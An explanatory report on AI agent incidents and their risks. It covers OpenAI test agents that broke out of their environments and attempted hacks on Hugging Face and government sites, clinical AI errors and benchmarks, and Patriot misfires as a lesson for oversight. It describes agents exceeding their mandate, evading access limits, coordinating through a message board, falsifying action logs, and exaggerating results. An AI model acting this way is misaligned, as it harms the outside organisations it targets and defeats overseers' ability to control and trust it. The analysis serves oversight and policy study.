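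A bipartisan committee that parliament set up in August is conducting the inquiry. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the early advice the committee sent Albanese on 12 October. The committee wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wants companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in the country, and it calls for an immediate review of the protections on government data.

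The Australian government carried out its own rapid review and accepted all of the review's recommendations in November, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (roughly, "Australia tightens oversight of AI after OpenAI agent's intrusion"). They include a duty to report such incidents immediately and a new regulator that can impose penalties, which the government plans to legislate in 2027. Until then, AI companies can choose whether to disclose a breach.

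### What outsiders could see

Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, looked for similar behaviour in about 30,000 public scans from a free service that checks web addresses (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). Agents had apparently used the service to get around limits on their internet access. The scans run from November 2025 to September 2026, though the researchers are less sure that the November activity came from the same agents. The evidence is firmer from 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate methods as earlier ones failed.

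On three known occasions, agents tried to hack a site after ordinary requests for data had failed. Only one target, the AIHW, was a health site, and the attempt there took place on 20 and 21 June. The others were the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a publisher of American government data. Mint reports only seven probes at the university and 12 at Data USA. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. At the AIHW, the agents got round the site's controls against automated visitors and fetched the file they wanted from another server, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) notes that the file was public.

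Cable and colleagues link the AIHW and Data USA attempts, but not the New Mexico attempt, to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They base the link on matching targets, tactics and timing.

The researchers confirmed no successes among the attempts they identified. They can't rule out successful attacks that left no public trace, because agents tried in mid-June to register an account with the scanning service, and account holders can keep their scans private. The Medicare breach is a good reason to take that possibility seriously. An agent got into the portal about two days before the AIHW attempts, yet the portal is not among the three targets, and Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI.

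A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reports two further hacking attempts, both unsuccessful, against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archives. It also describes aggressive probing of other sites, including the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The researchers found no case in these data of an agent obtaining non-public information.

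Two other health cases were less serious than the Medicare breach. ICT&health reports that a program tried to submit a query to a public statistics service at the CDC, accepted the terms of use and got an error message. The security company Asymmetric Security also found signs that agents had explored the website of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The clinic said it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Neither case involved agents that a hospital had installed itself.

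Other developers' models do this too. In October a volunteer post on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get past website restrictions during public benchmark runs. Again, no attempt was shown to have succeeded. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no incidents involving the country's government websites. Comparing developers on this evidence is hard because much of what outsiders know about OpenAI comes from the company's search of its own records.

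### Negligence or loss of control

Agents in both incidents were rogue in the sense that they went outside their mandate. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was out of scope for their tasks. But in ordinary use "rogue" also suggests software with a will of its own, which can make a company's mistakes look like events outside its control.

The case for negligence rests largely on OpenAI's own timeline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June staff knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and let the run continue. By 5 July they knew that agents had taken control of the service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about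 the message board or its significance, and tests resumed two days later.

A related argument is that the agents did what their training rewarded. OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and for working with other agents. The agents that set up the July message board had also trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. If using them raised a model's scores, training would have reinforced their use. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Cable and colleagues consider their data consistent with agents learning such methods over one or more training runs, but don't claim to have proved it.

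Others see the start of a loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she writes in a personal capacity. Two details support her concern. OpenAI closed one route on 5 July, and agents had found another by 8 July. The agents also researched ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded in a small way in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. No agent in METR's earlier collection of incidents had erased the evidence from its logs, so this is worrying even at a small scale.

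Both readings could be true, since a company can be careless with a system that would be hard to control anyway. If negligence is the main explanation, stopping the run in June and isolating the agents properly should prevent a repeat, but if the deeper problem is control, similar models would keep finding ways around even a competent operator's restrictions.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

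- **Training records.** OpenAI could check whether runs in which agents got outside access earned higher scores, and whether the behaviour spread as a result. That would support the view that the agents learned a rewarded shortcut.
- **Repeat tests.** Researchers could give the same models tasks that are possible, an explicit ban on outside systems and nothing to gain from cheating. Agents that broke the ban anyway would be much harder to explain by a badly designed test.
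- **The target of the concealment.** The falsified records seem to have been for an automated scorer. Deliberate efforts to mislead the staff who could shut the agents down would be stronger evidence of lost control.
- **The response to a shutdown.** OpenAI reports that it had shut down the model family by 23 July, apart from one little-used version that it found on 29 July. That suggests it could stop the agents once it decided to.

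METR has called for independent investigations that cover most of this, including the role of particular training runs and whether agents tried to deceive people. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. METR couldn't settle these questions in its August investigation because OpenAI had excluded the training incidents and its own response from the scope.

On present evidence, negligence is a good explanation for why the agents got as far as Hugging Face, since staff had seen the problem and had at least two chances to stop it. It explains less about why the agents behaved as they did. The most likely reason is that their training rewarded the behaviour, but outsiders have not been able to check this. If so, other agents could behave the same way, because developers train many of them to be persistent.

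### When the loss falls on outsiders

PocketOS lost a weekend to its coding agent, but it had also benefited from the agent's work. It chose the tool, held the token and could have kept better backups. A company in that position can weigh what an agent saves against what it might destroy, and has good reason to do so carefully.

Hugging Face and Services Australia gained nothing from OpenAI's tests, had no say in what the agents could reach, and could not switch them off. An outside organisation can limit its losses by improving its defences, which reduces the harm per action, and by lowering the cost of recovery. It can also block an attack it notices, but the developer mostly controls how fast the agents act and how long they keep running.

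Economists call this kind of cost an externality, meaning that part of it falls on someone other than the party making the decision. As an invented example, suppose a developer's test agents will cause $20,000 of damage to the developer and $100,000 to outsiders in an average year, and better isolation would prevent all of it for $50,000. The developer would spend $50,000 to save itself only $20,000, even though the isolation would prevent $120,000 of damage in total. A company that looks only at its own losses will tend to spend too little on safety, even if it estimates the risks correctly.

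A developer bears part of the harm its agents do to other organisations, through lost reputation, legal claims and new regulation. Shortly before the October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, and it has notified over 100 organisations. But a breach that stays secret does the developer very little harm, so a company that can choose when to disclose has some control over how much of the harm it bears.

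The incidents made work for outside organisations even where the agents did little lasting damage. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company had to switch to a model it could run itself. According to Willison, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents and hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its data services. Organisations that were not breached may still have to spend staff time confirming it.

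Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible. He described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", and a criminal could have exploited the same weakness, so Services Australia had reason to fix it even if AI agents didn't exist. But under this approach, a very large number of website owners would have to pay for protection against agents they don't use, when a few developers could reduce the same risk at its source.

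Organisations that never bought the agent also have a harder time recovering their losses, because they have no contract with its supplier and must rely on general law or the developer's goodwill. PocketOS could complain to its suppliers and presumably had contracts that set out what they owed it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies liability and redress as gaps in the UK's rules.

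## AI agents in hospitals: false records, leaked notes and the step to placing orders

The Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent entered held statistics, so no patient's treatment depended on it. Hospital records are more sensitive because doctors, nurses and pharmacists act on them. Two well-documented failures of AI in clinical work, one in England and one in Ontario, involved tools that could do little more than write or send notes. Hospitals are now testing agents that can book appointments, deal with insurers and prepare prescriptions, and many rely on the kind of human check that failed in England.

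### A false diabetes diagnosis in England

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London, who had never had diabetes, received an invitation to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the mistake through his medical records. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, and his family doctor's practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health, to summarise incoming documents. An Annie summary from around that time listed chest pain, shortness of breath and likely angina from heart disease, as well as type 2 diabetes and a set of drugs with doses, but didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

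Annie suggests a summary and some codes, and a member of staff decides what to file, so it isn't an agent. Matthew Noble, a doctor who replied for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that the reviewer had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. He called it a one-off human error.

On this account, the reviewer had read the summary and rejected it, so automation bias wasn't the problem. The check failed at the next step, when the software let the reviewer file the uncorrected version. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That seems right, since rewriting an invented document leaves more room for a slip than correcting a typo. Spotting the invented address took no medical judgement, so a simple program could have compared the sender with a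 list of real hospitals and refused to file the summary.

The false entry presumably triggered the screening invitation, although nobody has confirmed the link. The day after opening the letter, the patient went to a blood test he had already booked, where a nurse questioned the diagnosis. The known harm was brief worry and some wasted time. The harm could have been worse if a doctor had relied on the false drug list in an emergency, or if the patient had been less sure of his own medical history.

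### A note-taker at an Ontario hospital

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss liver patients. Otter.ai, an AI note-taker the hospital had not approved, joined the meeting, recorded it and emailed a summary with access to the full transcript. Hannay (2025) reported the case for The Globe and Mail in *AI bot recorded doctors’ meeting, sent patient info*. The fullest account is a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

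The Otter account belonged to a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him from the invitation. When he installed Otter on his own device in September 2024, the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar. The transcript contained the names, diagnoses and treatment details of seven patients, and the email went to a list of 65 people.

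The hospital discovered the breach only because of that email. Of the 65 people, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former doctor removed hospital material from his own devices, but did not respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording. The regulator criticised the hospital for not asking Otter.ai directly. Thirteen months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that the recording had been deleted. It had also taken 85 days to report the breach to the regulator and write to the patients.

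It is debatable whether this was a rogue agent. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes the tool as the doctor's AI agent, which attended the meeting in his place. But it may have followed a fixed rule to join every meeting in the calendar, which would make it closer to ordinary automation. The doctor had given the tool access to his calendar, but the hospital had not authorized it to act. It still had that access 15 months after the access was no longer needed.

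The hospital now blocks AI note-takers on its own network, but that probably wouldn't have stopped a tool that joined from outside through a former employee's account. The regulator recommended an online lobby, where the host must admit each participant, and an audit of how the hospital withdraws access when staff leave. Either could have prevented the breach, though the lobby would have worked only if the host checked the names.

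### What changes when software can act

A note has no effect until somebody reads it, whereas an order or a booking sets other people to work. Some AI note-takers are already moving in that direction and can also write referral letters and messages to patients, according to DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*, a law firm's summary of guidance that the Ontario regulator issued in January 2026. According to KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026), systems like the one that breached the Medicare portal are already used in hospital billing and scheduling, and increasingly in decisions about patients.

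Errors in administrative work can affect treatment too. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves an appointment without taking into account why it was urgent. An agent could also delay treatment by leaving a document out of a prior authorisation request, which a hospital sends to an insurer to get a treatment approved in advance. Discharge planning involves pharmacies, transport and follow-up care, so if an agent enters the wrong date, a patient may arrive home before the medicines or the carer. Staff then have to contact several organisations that have already acted on the wrong date.

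Medication orders carry the most direct risk, but it isn't clear how many hospitals let agents handle them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 28% of American health organisations in Imprivata's survey had agents in production, compared with 3% in Microsoft's. Both figures are uncertain because they come from vendor surveys with different respondents and questions.

Brinsa, who runs a consultancy blog, lists further weaknesses in the Imprivata survey. The often-quoted 72% is the share of organisations where staff at least occasionally deploy AI tools without formal approval, not the share of tools that lack approval. The report also omits how Imprivata's pollster recruited the 250 respondents and how many people declined.

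The survey's figures on logins are more useful, if they are even roughly right. Agents work under a clinician's login in 35% of the organisations, and another 46% use both clinicians' logins and separate accounts for software. An agent using a clinician's login has that clinician's permissions, just as a coding agent using an engineer's login has the engineer's, and the hospital's logs may record the agent's orders as the clinician's.

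### One wrong order, from agent to patient

Suppose a hospital has an agent check potassium results each morning and order a supplement for patients whose level is low. The rule is 10 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for potassium doses) for every 0.1 that the result falls below 3.5. The agent opens the wrong patient's results, finds a level of 3.1 and orders 40 mEq for a man with kidney disease whose own level is 5.4, already high. Too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat, and damaged kidneys are slow to remove it.

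Hospitals differ in their procedures, but this invented order would typically meet most of the following checks.

| Check | What it involves | Would it stop this order? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Software outside the model limits what the agent can submit | Yes, if the agent may only draft orders, at least until a doctor signs |
| Doctor's approval | A doctor reads the draft and signs it | Only if the doctor looks at this patient's own result |
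| Order-entry alerts | Software compares the order with allergies, other drugs and dose limits | Not on dose alone, because 40 mEq is an ordinary amount. A rule that reads the latest potassium result would |
| Pharmacist's review | A pharmacist compares the order with the patient's record before releasing the drug | Probably, since potassium level and kidney function are standard things to check |
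| Barcode scan | A nurse scans the wristband and the medicine | No, because both match the order |
| Nurse's own judgement | The nurse asks why a kidney patient is getting potassium | Perhaps |
| Follow-up blood test | Staff measure potassium again | Not before the dose, but it could limit the harm |

If the doctor, the alerts and the pharmacist each independently missed one bad order in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But their misses may not be independent. If the agent also writes "potassium 3.1" in the patient's notes, and all three rely on the note instead of the laboratory result, they would tend to miss the same orders, and the share that gets through could be closer to one in ten. This is a common-mode failure. In the English case, a false entry got into the record even after a reviewer had noticed it.

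A tenfold overdose would be more dangerous than an ordinary-looking error but easier to stop, since a dose limit should catch it. The pharmacist is a good safeguard against ordinary-looking errors, as long as the hospital doesn't replace the laboratory results the pharmacist sees with an agent's summary.

### Tests in simulated health records

MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, tests agents in a simulated medical records system. It has 300 tasks written by physicians, in ten categories, and uses the de-identified records of 100 real patients. An agent gets up to eight rounds to look up information or submit orders. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks. It succeeded on about 85% of the questions but only about 54% of the tasks that could require an order.

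Better software around a model can raise its score substantially. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a calculator, simpler tools for using patient records and instructions to plan before acting, and it scored 91% on the original MedAgentBench tasks. One of its errors was to order potassium whether or not the patient's level was low. The researchers then added a memory that turned past failures into new instructions, and the score rose to 98%.

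The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because the tasks in each category are variations on one template, so a lesson from one failure applies directly to the rest. For instance, the instructions for a diabetes task required the agent to order a new blood test if the last one was over a year old, but didn't cover patients with no earlier test. The memory supplied the answer that the graders counted as correct. A hospital would have to discover such ambiguities for itself, possibly after the agent had acted on the wrong interpretation.

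Longer tasks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which family doctors had asked specialists for advice. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average. Unlike the simulated record in MedAgentBench, the one in *PhysicianBench* saves each order, so graders can check whether it exists. GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models tested, completing 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 32%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28% of the tasks on all three attempts. Developers have released newer models since the study appeared in May 2026, so these scores may understate what the best agents can do.

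An agent can fail a task without doing anything dangerous, because it must pass every checkpoint and each task has between six and seven on average. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about half the tasks. About 50% of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning, 19% carrying out actions, 18% documentation and 12% finding data. The two best models rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

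The agent's most common failure in carrying out actions was to write the right order in its note but never place it. In a real hospital this could be worse than an obvious failure, because a colleague who read the note would think the patient was already getting the drug, and the pharmacist would have no order to question.

Agents do no better on insurance paperwork, which may seem a safer place to start. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested them on long administrative workflows such as prior authorisation. The best of the 30 combinations of model and software completed 28% of the tasks on one attempt, and none completed even 20% on all three attempts. When agents had to work through every task in one session, the success rate fell to 3.8%. In a test that simulated both the hospital and the insurer, the best authorisation agents completed no tasks.

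### Errors that the graders miss

A benchmark score also depends on how well the grader recognises mistakes. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and planted one error in each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six AI models then judged the 416 faulty runs and the correct originals. Each judge's score was the share of faulty runs it flagged minus the share of matching correct runs it flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

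Judges given only the agent's final answer scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When given the agent's actions, reasoning and retrieved data, they averaged 0.75. Misreported values were still the hardest errors to catch, even though the judges had the true value in the record. In some cases, a judge mentioned the contradiction in its explanation but still rated the run as safe. MedGemma, the only judge with specialized medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all.

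MedAgentBench's own grader caught 91% of the planted errors overall but none of the 38 skipped blood tests. An agent that orders potassium without checking the patient's potassium level can still get full marks if the order happens to be right. A separate set of fixed rules caught all 38 but missed every wrong drug or test code. The rules and a majority of the AI judges together caught 97% of all errors.

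Automated checking is less ready than that figure suggests. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be genuine, so staff would probably get used to dismissing them. Programmers who approved agents' commands became less careful after dozens of requests, and there is no obvious reason why doctors would be different.

### Has an agent injured a patient?

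As of November 2026, no hospital, court or regulator appears to have publicly confirmed that an autonomous AI agent injured a patient. The simulations can't show whether agents have harmed real patients. MedAgentBench acknowledges orders without saving them, and only three of its 300 tasks require a medication order, so Ghafouri had to write 15 more. She rated potential harm using fixed rules that clinicians have not reviewed.

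A simulation also has no patient to get better or worse, and usually no pharmacist or nurse, so it is hard to know whether the scores overstate or understate the danger. Hospitals would catch many of the errors that count as failures in a test, but they also have interruptions, incomplete records and staff who may check less carefully once an agent has been right for a month. A better test would run an agent alongside normal care without letting it place orders, then compare its proposals with what the clinicians did and with how the patients fared.

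The lack of confirmed injuries is weak reassurance. Few agents seem to have the authority to order treatment, so there have been few chances for one to cause harm. An injury could also be hard to trace to an agent, because if the agent uses a doctor's login, the record may attribute its order to the doctor. The NHS described the English case as human error, and an injury that arose the same way might also be counted as human error in the statistics.

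### What stopping medical claims costs

Faults in billing and authorisation agents are more likely to delay payments than to hurt a patient directly. The 2024 shutdown of Change Healthcare gives an idea of the damage when that work stops on a large scale. Criminals caused the shutdown, and no AI agent was involved.

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Attackers used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. On 21 February 2024 they locked the company's systems with ransomware. UnitedHealth disconnected Change to keep the attack from spreading, and hospitals across the country lost their usual way of getting paid. The main software for medical claims began coming back online in the week of 18 March.

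The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. It found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in authorising treatment. Nearly 60% of those with cash-flow problems said the effect on revenue was at least $1 million a day. The association lobbies for hospitals and was seeking government help at the time, so it had reason to emphasise the damage.

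Insurers paid much of this money late, but a hospital that is short of $1 million a day for 26 days has to find $26 million for wages and medicines in the meantime. UnitedHealth lent health providers nearly $9 billion to keep them going and estimated its own costs for the year at about $3 billion.

A faulty billing agent at one hospital would not cause disruption on this scale, but an agent with broad privileges at a company like Change Healthcare might. Its operator would face a similar choice between leaving the affected system running and stopping payments. A hospital can shut off a billing agent with much less disruption if it already has another way to submit claims and enough staff who know how to file them.

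### Device rules and the human reviewer

Medical device law is based mostly on a product's intended purpose, so it has no simple category for agents. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, listed Annie as a Class I device, the lowest-risk group, which also includes bandages and examination lights. Manufacturers can generally register Class I devices without an outside assessment, but Class IIa, the next level up, requires one. Anima was seeking Class IIa registration when Nolan reported the false diagnosis.

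In July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on voice tools that record consultations. Under the guidance, medical device law covers tools that support diagnosis or treatment, or that act automatically without a clinician's review, but not tools that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, had told Nolan a year earlier that summarising already gives software a medical purpose because it changes the original text. The English case supports him, since the summary created the false diagnosis.

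The MHRA's boundary brings agents that act alone under medical device law, but it also gives suppliers a reason to include a clinician as a formality, even if that person has ten seconds to check each document. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for evidence of how many planted errors reviewers catch under normal working conditions.

American law makes a similar distinction. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts scheduling, billing and other administrative software from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It also exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An agent that places orders on its own is unlikely to meet that condition. An authorisation agent probably counts as administrative software, although it can also harm a patient by wrongly delaying treatment.

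States separately regulate who may prescribe. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Renewals are a fairly cautious place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

### Going back to paper

Hospitals have long prepared for losing their computers, and American health-privacy rules require them to have an emergency plan. Staff typically switch to a read-only copy of the records, printed medication lists and paper order forms, then enter what they wrote on paper once the system returns. Many hospitals had to use these procedures during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Working on paper is slow and introduces errors, such as illegible doses and missing allergy warnings, so it works best for short periods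 and with staff who have practised.

These plans assume that everyone can tell when the system has failed. A rogue agent could add false entries to the records while the system kept running normally, and the read-only copy would contain the same entries. Switching to paper would stop the agent from adding more, but staff would copy the existing false entries onto the paper forms.

A hospital that uses agents needs to be able to cut off an agent while keeping patient records available. It also needs a list of everything the agent has entered or ordered since the fault began, so that pharmacists can check the medication orders first. The hospital can produce that list quickly only if the agent has its own login. If the agent has been using a doctor's login, someone will have to go through all the orders placed under it and ask the doctor which ones they remember placing.

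## Military systems: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and today's AI agents

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, the American air-defence system Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These are two of the best-documented cases of military automation attacking the wrong target. Patriot classified objects by rules that people had programmed, not with an AI model. But its crews, like a doctor reviewing an order drafted by an AI agent, had to judge a machine's output under pressure, and they had about a minute to do it.

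### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night after a mission over Iraq and had just started descending from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly at the battery's crew. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

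Patriot's computer had compared the aircraft's flight profile and its failure to answer the query with programmed criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Several other failures had to coincide with the broad criteria:

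- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit might not have shown a warning. The crew had procedures for flying without IFF but didn't know they needed them.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery didn't have those codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of air traffic.
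- The published procedures for returning aircraft took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, while the British summary calls them fully trained. Both could be accurate, since the training focused on generic threats and gave little practice in recognising false alarms.

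US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors, five of them about Patriot and its use. The British explanation is more complete because, although a working IFF would have prevented the launch, narrower criteria or a crew with more practice at spotting errors might have prevented it too.

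### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired at anything. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later effort to improve operators' vigilance.

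According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under its command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker found a Navy jet returning to its aircraft carrier. The interceptor hit the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

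Central Command's account is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the jet and also took it for a missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, but Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which he considered unfair.

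The two accounts conflict on whether anybody meant to fire. Hawley knew the system well, but he was writing 14 years later and had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had some stake in being proved right. Central Command's published summary doesn't explain how trained operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than the people relying on it thought. If the same interference or classification rules caused both batteries to misidentify the plane, this was a common-mode failure.

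### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Patriot's error rate was low relative to the number of coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 flights during the 30-day campaign. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. It also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, almost certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, therefore hit friendly aircraft.

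Both percentages are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small chance of misclassifying each flight produced a large share of the engagements. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The system would have looked excellent in a test that used only incoming missiles.

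Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of all kinds, where misidentification is much more likely. When Patriot was introduced in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot faced Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people to direct each step of an interception. The Army came away very confident in the system, then staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

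An Army general later summed up the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People usually develop automation bias on their own, but the Army had taught it to these operators.

### What the armed forces changed

The quickest remedy came after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from Air Force controllers. Patriot didn't fire again in that campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that needed stopping. The restriction was still in force in 2017.

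Other changes addressed specific faults. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors, IFF repairs, and software and displays that give operators more control. The Army began teaching crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to question its classifications.

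Hawley was not satisfied. Training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they were proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents

Patriot followed fixed rules and could not devise a plan or look for another way to reach its goal, which made its mistakes easier to diagnose than an agent's. The British inquiry could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. A language model has no equivalent list for an investigator to read, and it may answer the same question differently the next time. An agent could do better in one respect, because it might check a flight schedule or ask headquarters about a doubtful track if its operators had given it the means.

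The lessons about people apply more directly to AI agents. Human approval adds little safety if the approver has one symbol to go on, a minute to decide and instructions to trust the machine. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. An agent's draft plan or supply request can usually wait longer than a minute for approval, but a commander who has to approve hundreds of drafts may spend no longer than that on each.

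The standby order shows how a safeguard can cause an accident. Commanders had added a barrier without changing the system's mode, so an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire. A company could make the same mistake by pausing an agent but leaving its queue of approved payments intact. Whoever restarted the agent to investigate the fault would also release the payments.

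### What armed forces use agents for in 2026

The largest confirmed use is office work on the Pentagon's unclassified networks. The count of more than 100,000 agents there doesn't separate logistics tools from those that write up meetings, so it is hard to tell how many help manage supplies or whether any can place orders.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites technology companies' confirmation that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units have used language models in intelligence work to sort stolen email, translate documents and outline networks. A person could do all of this with a chatbot, so it doesn't show that those units use agents.

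The evidence for agents is better in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The agent also exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. This is one company's account, and it doesn't identify the group as a military unit. The agent wasn't rogue from the attackers' point of view, because they had set it on those targets.

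Planning agents are known mostly from announcements. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI to use agents for planning at American commands in the Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added a project called Agent Network, for agents that support battle management, from campaign planning to attacks on targets. Neither announcement is evidence of what an agent has done in an operation. Dubber and Lazar also mention COA-GPT, a research system that drafts and refines operational plans within minutes.

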